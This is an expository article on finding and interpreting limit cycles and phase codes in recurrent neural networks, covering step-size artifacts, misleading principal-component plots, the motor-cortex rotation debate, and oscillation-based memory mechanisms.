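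SCYFI can miss cycles even though it solves for them exactly. It is certain to find a cycle only in the limit of many random restarts, and only up to the largest $k$ that the user tries. An orbit that moves around a closed curve without ever repeating contains no $k$-cycle, so SCYFI can't find it for any $k$. The formula also fails when the matrix $I - A_k \cdots A_1$ has no inverse, as in a pure rotation by 30 degrees when $k = 12$.

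*Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* solves the matching problem in continuous time. An exact formula gives the trajectory within each linear region, so the only unknowns are where the cycle crosses the first boundary and how long it spends in each region. Requiring the path to close gives as many equations as unknowns. These equations apply to attracting, repelling and saddle cycles. The solver took less than 15 seconds for networks with fewer than 40 units, but it needs an initial guess of the regions visited and the time spent in each. It is therefore better at confirming a suspected cycle than at finding a new one.

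### Cycles created by the time step

A network can pass all of these tests and still have a cycle that the underlying continuous equation lacks. Jordan and colleagues note that a continuous system with one variable can't oscillate, but its discrete version can. To oscillate, the continuous system would have to move back through points where the flow carries it the other way.

Consider $dh/dt = -h - \tanh(2h)$, which decays to zero from any start. With Euler steps of size $\gamma$, it becomes

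$$h' = (1 - \gamma)\,h - \gamma \tanh(2h).$$

Close to zero, each step multiplies $h$ by $1 - 3\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.2$ the factor is 0.4, and the state decays as it does in the continuous equation. At $\gamma = 1$ the factor is $-2$, so the state overshoots zero by more each time until it alternates between about 0.957 and $-0.957$. This 2-cycle is strongly attracting, with a multiplier of about 0.03, but the continuous equation has no such cycle. The problem begins at $\gamma = 2/3$, where the factor reaches $-1$.

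The two-unit GRU with a 60-degree rotation, described earlier, is a similar case. Its only fixed point is attracting in the continuous portrait but repelling in the discrete network. Since the network's activity stays between $-1$ and 1 and has no other fixed point to settle at, it keeps moving.

If the GRU was trained with full steps, such a cycle is a real part of how it works. If the network stands for a continuous system such as a brain circuit, the cycle may be an artifact of the step size, and the researcher should repeat the test with smaller steps. If the cycle belongs to the continuous system, halving the step should roughly double the number of steps per revolution and leave the loop's shape and its period in seconds almost unchanged. In the one-unit example, the cycle instead disappears at $\gamma = 0.5$.

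## When does a principal-component plot mislead?

A cycle created by the time step is still a cycle of the simulated network. A PC plot can show a loop when the network has no cycle, or one loop when it has two cycles. Because PCA ignores the order of the states, a smooth closed curve doesn't show whether the network would repeat the loop.

### Loops made by the analysis

For example, a network might have five units in a row. Unit 1 is on at steps 1 and 2, unit 2 at steps 2 and 3, and so on up to unit 5 at steps 5 and 6. A bump of activity passes once along the row without any unit oscillating, and the network is silent for a long time before and after.

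Because the recording is mostly silence, the mean activity is close to zero and we can ignore it. Each unit is on for two steps, neighbours are on together for one step, and units further apart never overlap. Up to a constant factor, the covariance matrix is therefore

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ \tfrac12 & 1 & \tfrac12 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & \tfrac12 & 1 & \tfrac12 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & \tfrac12 & 1 & \tfrac12\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & \tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

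Each entry depends only on the distance between the two units. To find the eigenvectors, try a wave along the row, $v_l = \sin l\theta$. At unit $l$, multiplying by $S$ gives

$$\sin l\theta + \tfrac12\big[\sin (l-1)\theta + \sin (l+1)\theta\big] = (1 + \cos\theta)\,\sin l\theta,$$

so the wave keeps its shape. The two end units lack a neighbour, but the formula still holds if the wave is zero at the missing positions 0 and 6. That requires $\theta = j\pi/6$ for $j = 1, \dots, 5$. The first component is half a wave along the row, the second is a full wave, and together they account for 67% of the variance.

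Projecting the activity onto these two components gives the following path:

| Step | Units on | PC1 | PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 1.08 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 1.08 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 4, 5 | 0.79 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.29 | −0.50 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 0 |

The plot shows a closed clockwise loop. A simple chain in which each unit switches on the next would produce such a loop, even though the chain's only attractor is zero activity.

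Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, use the same kind of matrix for any number of units, then model smoother bumps of activity. Unit $j$ has activity $\exp(-((t - bj - a)/\sigma)^2)$, so it peaks at time $bj + a$. If the recording covers the whole pass, the overlap of units $i$ and $j$ is proportional to $\exp(-b^2(i-j)^2/2\sigma^2)$, which again depends only on the distance between them. If $b = 0$, all units peak together and the loop collapses.

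If the row closes into a ring, the result is exact for any covariance $c$ that depends only on distance:

$$\sum_j c(i-j)\,e^{ \mathrm{i} k j} = \hat c(k)\, e^{\mathrm{i} k i},$$

where $\mathrm{i}$ in the exponent is the imaginary unit and $\hat c(k)$ is the Fourier transform of $c$. Sines and cosines of the same wavelength are eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue, so they come in pairs. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives the corresponding result for physical systems on a lattice that look statistically the same from every site. When activity is smooth, $\hat c$ is largest for long wavelengths, so the leading components are slow waves.

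Maxwell Shinn called these waves "phantom oscillations" in a 2023 paper. In their commentary on it, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that smoothness in time or space is enough to produce them. They point out that PCA of natural images has long been known to give Fourier components for the same reason. Because so much data is smooth, very different processes can have almost the same principal components.

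Even small differences in timing have this effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) considers neurons that all follow the same signal $z(t)$ with slightly different delays, as can happen when researchers pool neurons from separate recording sessions. A neuron with weight $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$ has activity

$$a_i z(t + \tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i \tau_i z'(t).$$

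The population now has a second component that looks like the derivative of the first. If $z$ is a single bump, plotting $z$ against $z'$ gives a loop that starts and ends at rest.

A random walk appears as an arch rather than a loop in a principal-component plot. For a long walk in many dimensions, component $k$ roughly follows $\cos(k\pi s)$, where $s$ runs from 0 to 1 over the recording, and its variance is proportional to $1/k^2$. The first two components therefore account for about 61% and 15% of the variance, and plotting them against each other gives a smooth parabola. *The purposeful drunkard*, an essay on plots of neural-network activity, warns that such plots can look purposeful even when each step is random.

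A real periodic orbit has wave-shaped components too. In *Interactions between Intrinsic and Stimulus-Evoked Activity in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Abbott, Rajan and Sompolinsky (2009) drove a random network of 1,000 units with a 5 Hz input whose phase differed between units. When the input was strong enough, the network's activity became periodic and followed a nearly circular orbit. The first two components were waves a quarter of a cycle apart, and later pairs carried the higher harmonics. A bump of activity that passes once around a ring of units also gives such pairs, so we can't tell from the shape of the components whether the activity repeats.

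The simplest safeguard with a trained network is to hold the input constant and keep running the network well past the end of the trial. The five-unit chain would stay silent, while a network with a limit cycle would keep cycling. Recordings can't be extended this way, but long ones may already contain many cycles. *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex* (2023) defines the phase as the angle of the activity in the PC plane, and this phase makes a full turn in each of the repeating sequences. The repetition rules out a single passing bump, although an outside rhythm could still be driving the activity.

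### The dispute over rotations in motor cortex

Neuroscientists have argued about this problem since 2012, when Churchland and colleagues reported that activity in monkeys' motor cortex rotates during reaching, even though reaching isn't rhythmic. They took the first six principal components $X$ and fitted the linear system $\dot X = MX$, requiring $M^\top = -M$ so that the system could only rotate the state. Their method, jPCA, displays the plane in which the fitted rotation is fastest. They interpreted the result as evidence that motor cortex works as a dynamical system and does not simply encode features of the movement.

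Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, reanalysed the data from 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach. When they sorted the neurons by the time of their peak activity, they saw that activity passed through the population in a wave, in roughly the same order for every reach. They split the sorted neurons into early, middle and late thirds and plotted the average activity of the three groups against one another. The resulting curved paths looked much like the published rotations. Shuffling the reaches separately for each neuron hardly changed these paths, so they didn't depend on how neurons varied together from reach to reach.

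They also simulated neurons that resembled motor cortex only in that they fired in a fixed order. Each neuron's firing rate rose and fell once per trial, with a random peak. jPCA normally subtracts each neuron's average across conditions, and the simulated conditions were at first so alike that this left only noise. jPCA produced circles once some conditions started later than others, but only if the neurons also differed in timing.

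In a further test, linear regression turned the real recordings into a figure of eight, and even predicted that shape for reaches left out of the fit. A linear map from 218 neurons has enough freedom to produce many curves, so this result does not show that motor cortex computes with figures of eight.

Other researchers had tried to answer the same objection with better shuffles. According to Kuzmina and colleagues, Michaels and colleagues had found that jPCA gives rotations even for simulated neurons that merely encode movement, and that the original shuffles couldn't detect this. Michaels's group designed a stricter shuffle that preserved the covariance between neurons, and their results still favoured the dynamical account. Later researchers argued that the earlier shuffles destroyed too much of the data to be a fair comparison. Using a more careful shuffle, they concluded that the structure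 was more than a by-product of simpler features. However, Proix and colleagues showed that covariance over time can create a "horseshoe" artefact, and another group found rotations in trained networks both with and without recurrent connections.

Kuzmina and colleagues compared 59 recordings from five datasets. A travelling wave fitted every dataset well, including recordings of grasping in which the original study had found no rotation. They concluded that a wave is enough to make the path for one condition rotate, but that many conditions rotate together only if their differences also have a suitable pattern. Projection also distorted some trajectories, which curved steadily in the full space but changed their direction of turning on the PC plane.

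I think the critics are right that a rotating plot is weak evidence for a particular mechanism. But a sequence of activity doesn't rule out a dynamical system, since recurrent connections could produce the sequence. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* (2021) found strong jPCA rotations in a trained recurrent network and treated them as a by-product of units becoming active in sequence. The network was a dynamical system, but the rotations didn't show which dynamical system it was.

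The evidence is stronger when the phase predicts something that the analysis didn't fit. *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior* reports that in mice, a rotation identified from activity at rest predicted whether the animal would pull a lever after a cue. Because the cue came at a random time, aligning the data to it could not by itself have created the relationship. The prediction is still a correlation, but a passing wave after each cue would not explain it.

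### Loops sustained by noise

A network's state can keep circling indefinitely without a limit cycle. Suppose each step turns a two-dimensional state by 30 degrees, shrinks it to 95% of its length, and adds independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each coordinate. Without the noise, the state would lose almost half its radius in each revolution and soon come to rest. The noise keeps it turning at a typical radius of about 0.45, and short stretches of the trajectory look like a noisy limit cycle.

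The density of states helps to tell them apart. In this example, states are densest at the centre, while a limit cycle with weak noise leaves the centre nearly empty. This test can fail for a nonlinear network, because noise may also keep it moving along a narrow closed path. Torre and colleagues reported this in the networks mentioned earlier, which settled to one fixed point without input.

These networks imitated random processes called hidden Markov models. The simplest had two hidden states, one that emitted output 1 with 99% probability and another that emitted output 3 with 99% probability. It had a 5% chance of switching states at each step. Other models had up to five states in a chain, three states that could all reach one another, or four states in a ring.

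Torre and colleagues studied networks with 50 to 200 ReLU units and between 1 and 200 random inputs. Because no single output sequence was correct, training compared batches of the networks' sequences with batches of target sequences. It used the Sinkhorn divergence, which measures how much one collection must change to match another. The networks the team examined most closely, with 150 units and 100 random inputs, reproduced the targets' output frequencies and transitions.

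A natural design would have one attractor for each hidden state, with noise pushing activity between them. The trained networks instead followed closed orbits with slow regions for the different outputs. In a two-state network, activity lingered in one slow region while output 1 was likely, then moved quickly to the other. The researchers divided state space according to how long it usually took before a different output became the most likely:

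| Region | Typical time before the leading output changed | Local behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | more than 8 steps | almost all directions contract |
| Kick zone | 2 to 8 steps | a few directions expand |
| Transition | less than 2 steps | fast movement towards the next cluster |

Thirty runs of the network started from the same state and shared varying amounts of random input. When they started in a cluster, different noise drove the runs apart, and some left the cluster while others stayed. When they started in a transition region, the runs stayed close together whatever the noise. The noise therefore determined when the network left a cluster but had little effect on its path afterwards.

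In the two-state network, two groups of three "kick neurons" started the transitions, one group for each direction. Their inputs were strongly negative within a cluster, close to the ReLU threshold in the kick zone, and positive during a transition. Neurons in each group excited one another and inhibited the other group. Two larger populations, about 70 neurons in all, accumulated the noise and pushed the kick neurons towards or away from their threshold.

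Torre and colleagues tested this mechanism by changing the activity. The network got stuck in its current cluster when they silenced the kick neurons or removed the noise that reached those neurons through the larger populations. Doubling either signal made the activity overshoot the next cluster. Changes to neurons outside those populations left the switching intact. From the loop on the PC plane alone, they could not have distinguished this mechanism from a limit cycle with two slow stretches.

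The linear growth of the loop's radius with the input variance, which Torre and colleagues measured for variances from 0.1 to 4, is harder to interpret. Their explanation is that the average first-order effect of the noise is zero, so the second-order effect, which is proportional to the variance, dominates. However, the update rule they print is

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_{t-1} + W_{\text{in}} x_t),$$

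with no constant offsets. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for positive $c$, doubling every random input and the starting state would exactly double every later state. That quadruples the variance but only doubles the radius. Under this rule, the radius should therefore grow with the square root of the variance, and a truly linear relationship would need offsets or some other departure from the equation. Both relationships agree that the loop shrinks to nothing as the noise disappears.

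That limit suggests a good test, which is to reduce the noise in several steps and measure the loop each time. An attracting limit cycle approaches a fixed size, whereas a loop sustained by noise shrinks towards the fixed point. Running the network only at its training noise would not show the difference. Repeating the PCA on separate parts of the activity can also help. In the network trained on three fully connected states, Torre and colleagues needed a second PCA for each pair of slow regions to separate three orbits that the original projection had mixed.

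### Small directions that matter

A PC plot can also leave out the part of the activity that does the task. Suppose that a network stores one bit while its state goes round one of two circles,

$$(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ +0.1) \quad\text{or}\quad (\cos t,\ \sin t,\ -0.1),$$

and spends half its time on each. The first two coordinates have variance 0.5, and the third has variance $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The PC plane captures $1/1.01$, or 99%, of the variance, and the two circles coincide exactly on it. The remaining 1% holds the whole memory.

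The quiver plot can mislead too. For example, the circles could come from

$$\dot r = r(1-r^2), \qquad \dot\theta = 1, \qquad \dot z = z(0.01 - z^2),$$

where $r$ and $\theta$ are the radius and angle in the first two coordinates, and $z$ is the third. There are two attracting limit cycles, at $z = 0.1$ and $z = -0.1$. The PC plane passes through the mean, so it lies at $z = 0$, halfway between them. On that plane $\dot z$ is zero, so the off-plane displacement is zero everywhere and the arrows show a single attracting cycle. This cycle exists, but it is a saddle cycle: a small deviation in $z$ grows by about 6.5% per revolution until the state reaches one of the two real attractors. Pushing the state out of the plane would reveal them.

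A low-variance direction can hold a memory if the noise in that direction is small enough, regardless of the variance in other directions. If the noise in the third coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.02, the circles are ten standard deviations apart and easy to distinguish. If the standard deviation is 0.2, they overlap heavily, though the first two components would still explain about 95% of the variance.

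Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, showed that ordinary training can separate the readout from the leading components. They write the output as

$$z(t) = \rho(t)\,\|w_{\text{out}}\|\,\|h(t)\|,$$

where $w_{\text{out}}$ holds the readout weights and $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between these weights and the hidden state. If the weights are small, $\rho$ must be large to produce the required output, so the readout lines up with the leading components. They call this "aligned". If the weights are large, a small $\rho$ is enough, and the readout can be nearly perpendicular to the leading components, which they call "oblique".

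In one study, networks learned to produce two outputs that together rotated clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on a cue at the start. In an aligned network, the first two components reconstructed the output with an $R^2$ of 0.99. In an oblique network, the first two gave an $R^2$ of only 0.005, and a good reconstruction needed eight. Explained variance barely revealed this difference, since reaching 90% took four components in the aligned network and five in the oblique one.

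On the PC plane, the oblique network's activity moved in the same direction for both cues. The opposite rotations that produced the output were in low-variance components. That plot would have misled a reader about how the network represented the two directions.

Oblique networks may be common. The published version of *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* notes that standard software starts with large readout weights, which lead to oblique dynamics or, if training has no noise, to unstable solutions. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* (2025) started its networks with small readout weights but still measured $\rho$ in the 50 best networks of each architecture. This precaution is sensible because it checks the trained network directly.

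The leading components of an oblique network can still be important. Schuessler and colleagues pushed the hidden state once and then let the network run. In the oblique network, a push along the readout direction caused a large change in the output, but the rhythm soon returned to normal. A push of the same size along a leading component caused a lasting shift in phase. The large components therefore helped to sustain the rhythm, while small ones turned it into the output. In the aligned network, a push along either direction had lasting effects.

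The same measurements gave less extreme results in monkeys' brains. In recordings of monkeys pedalling with their hands, $\rho$ was only 0.04 to 0.07 for hand velocity, and reconstructing the velocity took 70–80% as many components as capturing 90% of the neural variance. When monkeys moved a cursor through a brain–computer interface, $\rho$ was 0.17 to 0.23. Better alignment was to be expected with those interfaces, because the experimenters had usually chosen readouts within the leading components.

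### Variance and dimension

Papers often summarise the number of important components with the participation ratio. Abbott and colleagues define it as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_a \tilde\lambda_a^2},$$

where $\tilde\lambda_a$ is the fraction of the variance along component $a$. If $n$ components share the variance equally, $N_{\text{eff}} = n$. For the two circles above it is 2.04, so the direction that stores the memory adds almost nothing.

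The participation ratio measures how variance spreads over straight directions. The dimension of an attractor is a different quantity. A closed curve has dimension one however it bends, but PCA needs at least two directions to contain it. Engelken and colleagues estimate attractor dimension from the Lyapunov exponents, ordered from largest to smallest. They count how many can be added before the sum becomes negative, then interpolate:

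$$D = k + \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{|\lambda_{k+1}|}.$$

Here $k$ is the largest number of exponents whose sum is at least zero. An attracting limit cycle in continuous time has one zero exponent and the rest negative, so $k = 1$ and $D = 1$.

The participation ratio can be higher or lower than the attractor's dimension. If a narrow bump of activity travels round a ring of 90 units, with each unit on for two steps as before, the path is a one-dimensional loop, but its participation ratio is about 59. Ten independent rhythms with unrelated periods, each in its own plane, fill a ten-dimensional attractor, but if one has amplitude 1 and the other nine have amplitude 0.1, the participation ratio is only about 2.4.

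Engelken and colleagues found that the PCA-based dimension of large random networks depended on whether they used activations or firing rates. As they strengthened the connections, both PCA-based estimates levelled off, while the attractor dimension peaked and then fell slightly. A low participation ratio therefore justifies plotting only a few axes only in the sense that those axes contain most of the variance.

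### Controls for a careful plot

The first comparison should be with an untrained network that has the same architecture, initial weights, inputs and noise, and the analysis should fit that network's principal components separately. A loop that appears before training can't be evidence that the network learned a rhythm. Abbott and colleagues' driven network, for example, had random connections and still traced a nearly perfect circle. Slow leading components aren't evidence of learning either. In *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* (2026), a model based on random connections predicts that components with more variance change more slowly, and brain recordings showed the same pattern.

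Shuffled data can show which features of the activity a loop depends on, but different shuffles answer different questions:

| Shuffle | What stays the same | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the time steps, using the same order for every unit | all covariances between units | the same components, but a scrambled path |
| Shift each unit's activity by a separate random time, wrapping around at the end | each unit's smoothness and rhythm | a loop can remain, with or without a real oscillation |
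| Exchange trial conditions separately for each unit | each unit's average time course | a loop caused by a common firing order can remain |

The second shuffle can leave a loop intact, because shifting each unit separately in time turns a set of sine waves into another set at the same frequency, which still traces a circle or an ellipse. If the loop survives, it didn't depend on the original timing between units, but the rhythm may still be real. The shuffled data should go through every step of the analysis, including the choice of plane, since a method such as jPCA selects planes for rotation in any dataset.

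Setting every input to zero could destroy a real limit cycle, because a rhythm may need a constant input, as in Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave generator. It is better to hold each task input constant at a value it has during the rhythm, and to control for noise separately. In Abbott and colleagues' network, the orbit existed only while the periodic input was strong, and without any input the activity was chaotic.

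Finally, a researcher should also analyze the components left out of the plot. Schuessler and colleagues plotted explained variance and the quality of output reconstruction against the number of components. In an oblique network, it takes many more components to reconstruct the output well than to explain most of the variance. The same comparison works for a stored memory, by trying to decode it from the plotted components and then from the ones left out. In the two-circle example, decoding accuracy on new trials would be at chance with the plotted components and perfect with the third.

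## How can a network store a memory or do arithmetic with a cycle?

When an input pushes the state off an attracting limit cycle, the state returns to the loop, but its phase can stay shifted. This shift can act as a memory of the input. Researchers call this way of storing information a phase code. If every input shifts the phase by a fixed amount, the shifts add up, and the total wraps around like the hours on a clock because a full turn returns the phase to its starting value. A phase carries information only relative to a reference, which can be a rhythm in the input or the time since the trial began.

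### How an input shifts the phase

The phase of a state on the cycle is the time since a chosen starting point, rescaled so that one period is 360 degrees. A push takes the state off the cycle, so we need to define phase there too. *The Utility of Phase Models in Studying Neural Synchronization* (2017) gives the usual definition. If we look at the state once every period, it converges to a point on the cycle, and we assign the original state the phase of that point. The states that share a phase form a surface called an isochron. *Phase Reduction of Limit Cycle Oscillators* (2025) shows a circular cycle whose isochrons are straight lines from the centre, and notes that the phase equals the angle only in this special case. In general, the angle of a point on a PC plot only approximates its phase.

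A phase response curve shows how far an input pulse shifts the phase, depending on the phase at which the pulse arrives. Suppose a cycle follows the unit circle, its isochrons are straight lines from the centre, and a pulse moves every state 0.2 to the right. A state at 90 degrees lands at 78.7 degrees, so it loses 11.3 degrees. A state at 270 degrees gains 11.3 degrees, and states at 0 and 180 degrees change only their radius. The phase response curve is roughly a sine wave, with delays between 0 and 180 degrees and advances between 180 and 360 degrees.

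If the pulse moves every state by 2 instead, they all land within 30 degrees of angle zero. This nearly erases the old phase, so the pulse acts as a reset. The change from shifting to resetting happens at a push of 1, which moves one state to the centre, where phase is undefined. *A geometric approach to Phase Response Curves and its numerical computation* (2018) describes the same transition for oscillators in general.

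Neither pulse is suitable for arithmetic, which needs the same shift whenever the input arrives. A push out of the plane can provide it. Let $z$ be a third coordinate that speeds up the rotation while it decays:

$$\dot r = r(1-r^2), \qquad \dot\theta = \omega + c z, \qquad \dot z = -z.$$

A pulse that raises $z$ from 0 to $p$ adds a total rotation of

$$\int_0^\infty c\,p\,e^{-t}\,dt = c\,p,$$

whatever the phase at which it arrives. If $cp$ is 120 degrees, the pulse advances the cycle by 120 degrees, and a pulse of $-p$ delays it by the same amount. Right after the pulse, the angle in the plane hasn't changed at all, because the whole shift comes later.

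*Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* estimates phase response curves from the PC plane as follows:

1. Measure the period from the peaks of the first principal component.
2. Apply a brief input pulse at a chosen phase, and record one period of activity.
3. Compute the phase at each step as the angle of the first two components.
4. Subtract the phase of an unperturbed run, and wrap the difference to lie between −180 and 180 degrees.
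5. Repeat for every input and every phase, and average each shift over the period.

Averaging over a whole period is useful when the state moves round the loop at an uneven speed. A constant shift in time then gives a difference in angle that rises and falls, but averaging over a full turn cancels these variations. But the first period after the pulse can include the approach to the final phase, which skews the average. In the three-coordinate example, if one period lasts five time constants of $z$, the average is 96 degrees instead of 120. Waiting a few periods before measuring would fix this.

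In one network trained to decide whether three digits add up to a multiple of 3, the measured curves were nearly flat. The sum of the mean shifts for the three digits predicted where the trials ended on the loop.

### Recognising sets of cards by adding angles

Murray found a phase code of this kind in a network trained on a simplified version of the card game SET. The network receives three cards, which are green, purple or red and otherwise identical. They form a valid set if the colours are all the same or all different. Each card appears for 20 ms, at varying times within a 500 ms trial. At the end of the trial, the network must output +1 for a valid set and −1 for an invalid one. The network had 100 units, and each colour was represented by a fixed list of 100 random numbers.

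Murray expected to find attracting fixed points in a hexagonal arrangement. The state would start at the central one, and each colour would push it a fixed distance in its own direction, towards another fixed point. The final fixed point would determine the answer.

On a trial without colours, the state went round a loop on the PC plane about twice. On trials with colours, it ended in one of three clusters along the loop, one for valid sets and two for invalid ones. Murray concluded that purple advanced the phase by 120 degrees and red delayed it by 120 degrees. Green disturbed the activity slightly, but he treated its phase shift as zero.

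With $p$ purple and $r$ red cards, the total shift is $120(p-r)$ degrees. For three cards, this is a whole number of turns when $p-r$ is 0 (three greens or one of each colour), 3 (three purples) or −3 (three reds), which are exactly the valid sets.

| Final phase | Colours, in any order | Number of sequences | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | three green, three purple, three red, or one of each | 9 | yes |
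| +120° | two green and a purple; two purple and a red; two red and a green | 9 | no |
| −120° | two green and a red; two red and a purple; two purple and a green | 9 | no |

A single linear readout can turn these phases into the right answers. If $\varphi$ is the phase measured from the valid cluster, then $\tfrac43\cos\varphi - \tfrac13$ equals +1 at 0 degrees and −1 at ±120 degrees. Murray similarly had to rotate the principal components by 60 degrees to find the axis that best separated valid from invalid trials.

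With its internal noise on, the network correctly classified all 27 test trials, one for each possible sequence. Always answering "invalid" would have scored 67%. Because there are only 27 sequences and the training set had 540 trials, the test mostly measured whether the network could handle new timings and noise.

Murray interpreted the mechanism as a finite-state automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that changes state according to each input symbol. Its states are the three phases. Purple moves the automaton one state forward, red moves it one state back, and green leaves it where it is. Murray confirmed two predictions of this interpretation, that the sequence purple, green, purple would end 120 degrees behind the valid phase and that red, green, red would end 120 degrees ahead of it.

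He also built a model by hand to reproduce the activity along the rotated axis:

$$f(t) = 7 \sin\!\Big(\frac{2\pi}{0.29}\,t + \int_0^t \phi(\tau)\,d\tau\Big) - 1.5.$$

Here $\phi$ is $2\pi/3$ while purple is on, $-2\pi/3$ while red is on, and zero otherwise. If time is in seconds, a 20 ms colour shifts the phase by only 0.042 radians (2.4 degrees). $\phi$ would have to be about 105 radians per second to produce the intended 120 degrees. The model also has a constant frequency, whereas the network moves around its loop at an uneven speed, and it replaces the network's complicated responses to the colours with smooth shifts. The model resembles the network's activity, but Murray built the phase shifts into it, so the resemblance shows only that such shifts are enough to produce curves of this shape.

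Murray inferred the limit cycle from the trajectories. Every trial began at the same hidden state, which was learned in training, and Murray doesn't report starting the network elsewhere, running it past the end of the trial, or computing a Poincaré map. A slowly decaying spiral could look much like a limit cycle over two turns. Trials with colours ended close to the loop that the network followed without them, which is some evidence that the loop attracts nearby trajectories.

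The code also depends on trial length. With a period of 290 ms and a steady speed, waiting another 145 ms would move every endpoint half a turn, making the readout above negative for valid sets and positive for invalid ones. The network can use this code because every trial ends at the same time.

### Two memories on the same loop

Noise is a problem for this kind of memory because accidental shifts persist just as deliberate ones do. If every step adds an independent error of 5 degrees, the typical error is about 35 degrees after 50 steps. After 200 steps it is about 71 degrees, which is more than the 60 degrees between each of Murray's clusters and the halfway point to the next.

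A rhythm in the input can correct these errors. Pals and colleagues gave networks of 512 units a reference oscillation of about 8 Hz, recorded from rat brains. During each 0.8-second trial, the network also received a pulse of stimulus *a* or *b*, lasting 125 to 175 ms. It then had to produce an oscillation that lagged the reference by 36 degrees after *a* and by 216 degrees after *b*. The reference started at a random phase, so the network couldn't solve the task by tracking the time since the trial began.

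In the plane that holds the recurrent activity of these rank-two networks, activity followed nearly the same loop after *a* as after *b*, so the stored memory could not be seen in the shape of the plot. It became visible only when the researchers marked the state at a fixed phase of the reference, because the marks for *a* and *b* fell at different places on the loop.

Adding the phase of the reference as a third coordinate separates the two loops, which pass through each other like links in a chain. These are the two attracting limit cycles that the Poincaré map revealed, one for each memory. The team trained the networks with 2 ms time steps but did this analysis with 0.5 ms steps, so the cycles are unlikely to be a product of the step size.

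A simplified equation shows how one rhythm can hold two memories. Let $\psi$ be the difference between the network's phase and the phase that it should have after *a*, and suppose that

$$\dot\psi = -k \sin 2\psi, \qquad k > 0.$$

This has stable points at 0 and 180 degrees, with unstable points halfway between them. Small errors in phase shrink, so noise no longer accumulates as it would on a free-running cycle. Now let stimulus *a* add a term:

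$$\dot\psi = -k\sin 2\psi - s\sin\psi.$$

A small deviation from 180 degrees changes at a rate of $s - 2k$ times its size. Once $s$ exceeds $2k$, 180 degrees becomes unstable and 0 degrees is the only stable phase. When the stimulus ends, both phases are stable again, but the state has already moved to 0 degrees.

Pals and colleagues found the same sequence of events in the trained network. They kept a stimulus on, gradually increased its strength, and recalculated the largest Floquet multiplier at each strength. Above a critical strength, only the cycle for that stimulus remained stable. The other stable cycle had collided with an unstable one, and both had disappeared.

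Both memories survived over a range of reference frequencies and amplitudes, but a slower reference worked only if it was also weaker. In some other ranges, the network oscillated at a whole-number multiple of the reference frequency and still had two stable cycles. Since brain rhythms vary in speed and strength, neuroscientists could look for this relationship between frequency and amplitude in recordings.

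To explain the mechanism further, Pals and colleagues replaced the network with two oscillators:

$$\dot\theta = \omega, \qquad \dot\phi = \omega + g(\phi,\theta).$$

The network can be modeled as two coupled oscillators, one for the reference and one for the network's own rhythm. The coupling function $g$ speeds up or slows down the network depending on the phases of both. This function was extracted from the trained weights, treating the radius of the loop as constant. Simulations of the two oscillators converged to two stable trajectories close to those of the full network, so phase alone was enough to explain the two memories.

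How the connections produce this behaviour is less certain. The team fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the weights and drew new networks from it, but most of these didn't do the task reliably. They then designed a working model by hand, with one population that generates the rhythm and two that couple it to the reference. Without a stimulus, the coupling terms that favour a single phase cancel, leaving terms that favour two. Each stimulus saturates one coupling population, and the other then pulls the network to its preferred phase. The model shows that such populations are sufficient for the task, but the trained networks may use a more complicated arrangement.

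The method extends to more memories. A network trained on four stimuli had four linked limit cycles. Having four cycles required terms in the coupling function that vary more quickly with phase. In the simplified equation, replacing $\sin 2\psi$ with $\sin 4\psi$ gives four stable phases.

Networks can also solve the task without a phase code in the individual units. In this second solution, the two stimuli saturated different groups of units, leaving them near the flat ends of their tanh functions. The remaining units passed on the reference either directly or with its sign reversed. This put the two cycles in different places on the plane, and each unit's average activity indicated the stimulus. Networks generally learned the phase solution if they had a linear readout of the activations and a penalty that kept average activations near zero. With a readout of the firing rates and no penalty,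 they generally learned the second solution. Networks with rank-one connections can't generate a rhythm by themselves, and those that learned the task used only average activity.

The phase solution didn't depend on the rank limit. Pals and colleagues trained networks with unrestricted connections, using the penalty, and again found two stable linked cycles. They plotted the cycles in a space based on the principal components of the recurrent input, which kept 77% of the variance in activity.

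### Keeping track of the time of day

Some tasks require a cycle that inputs don't shift. DelMastro, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with RNNs*, trained 32-unit networks on a flip-flop whose rules depend on the time of day. Each day lasts ten steps, five of daylight and five of night. The symbol *b* always sets the output to state 2, while *a* sets it to state 1 by day and state 2 by night. The sequence of symbols is random and carries no information about the time, so the network has to track the time itself.

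The hidden states of a trained network formed two rings when projected onto the first three principal components. Each ring corresponded to the last symbol received, and the position along it corresponded to the time modulo 10. With random input, the state could jump between rings at any step, but it had to advance about a tenth of a turn each time. When the input symbol never changed, the state circled an unstable fixed point about once every 10 steps.

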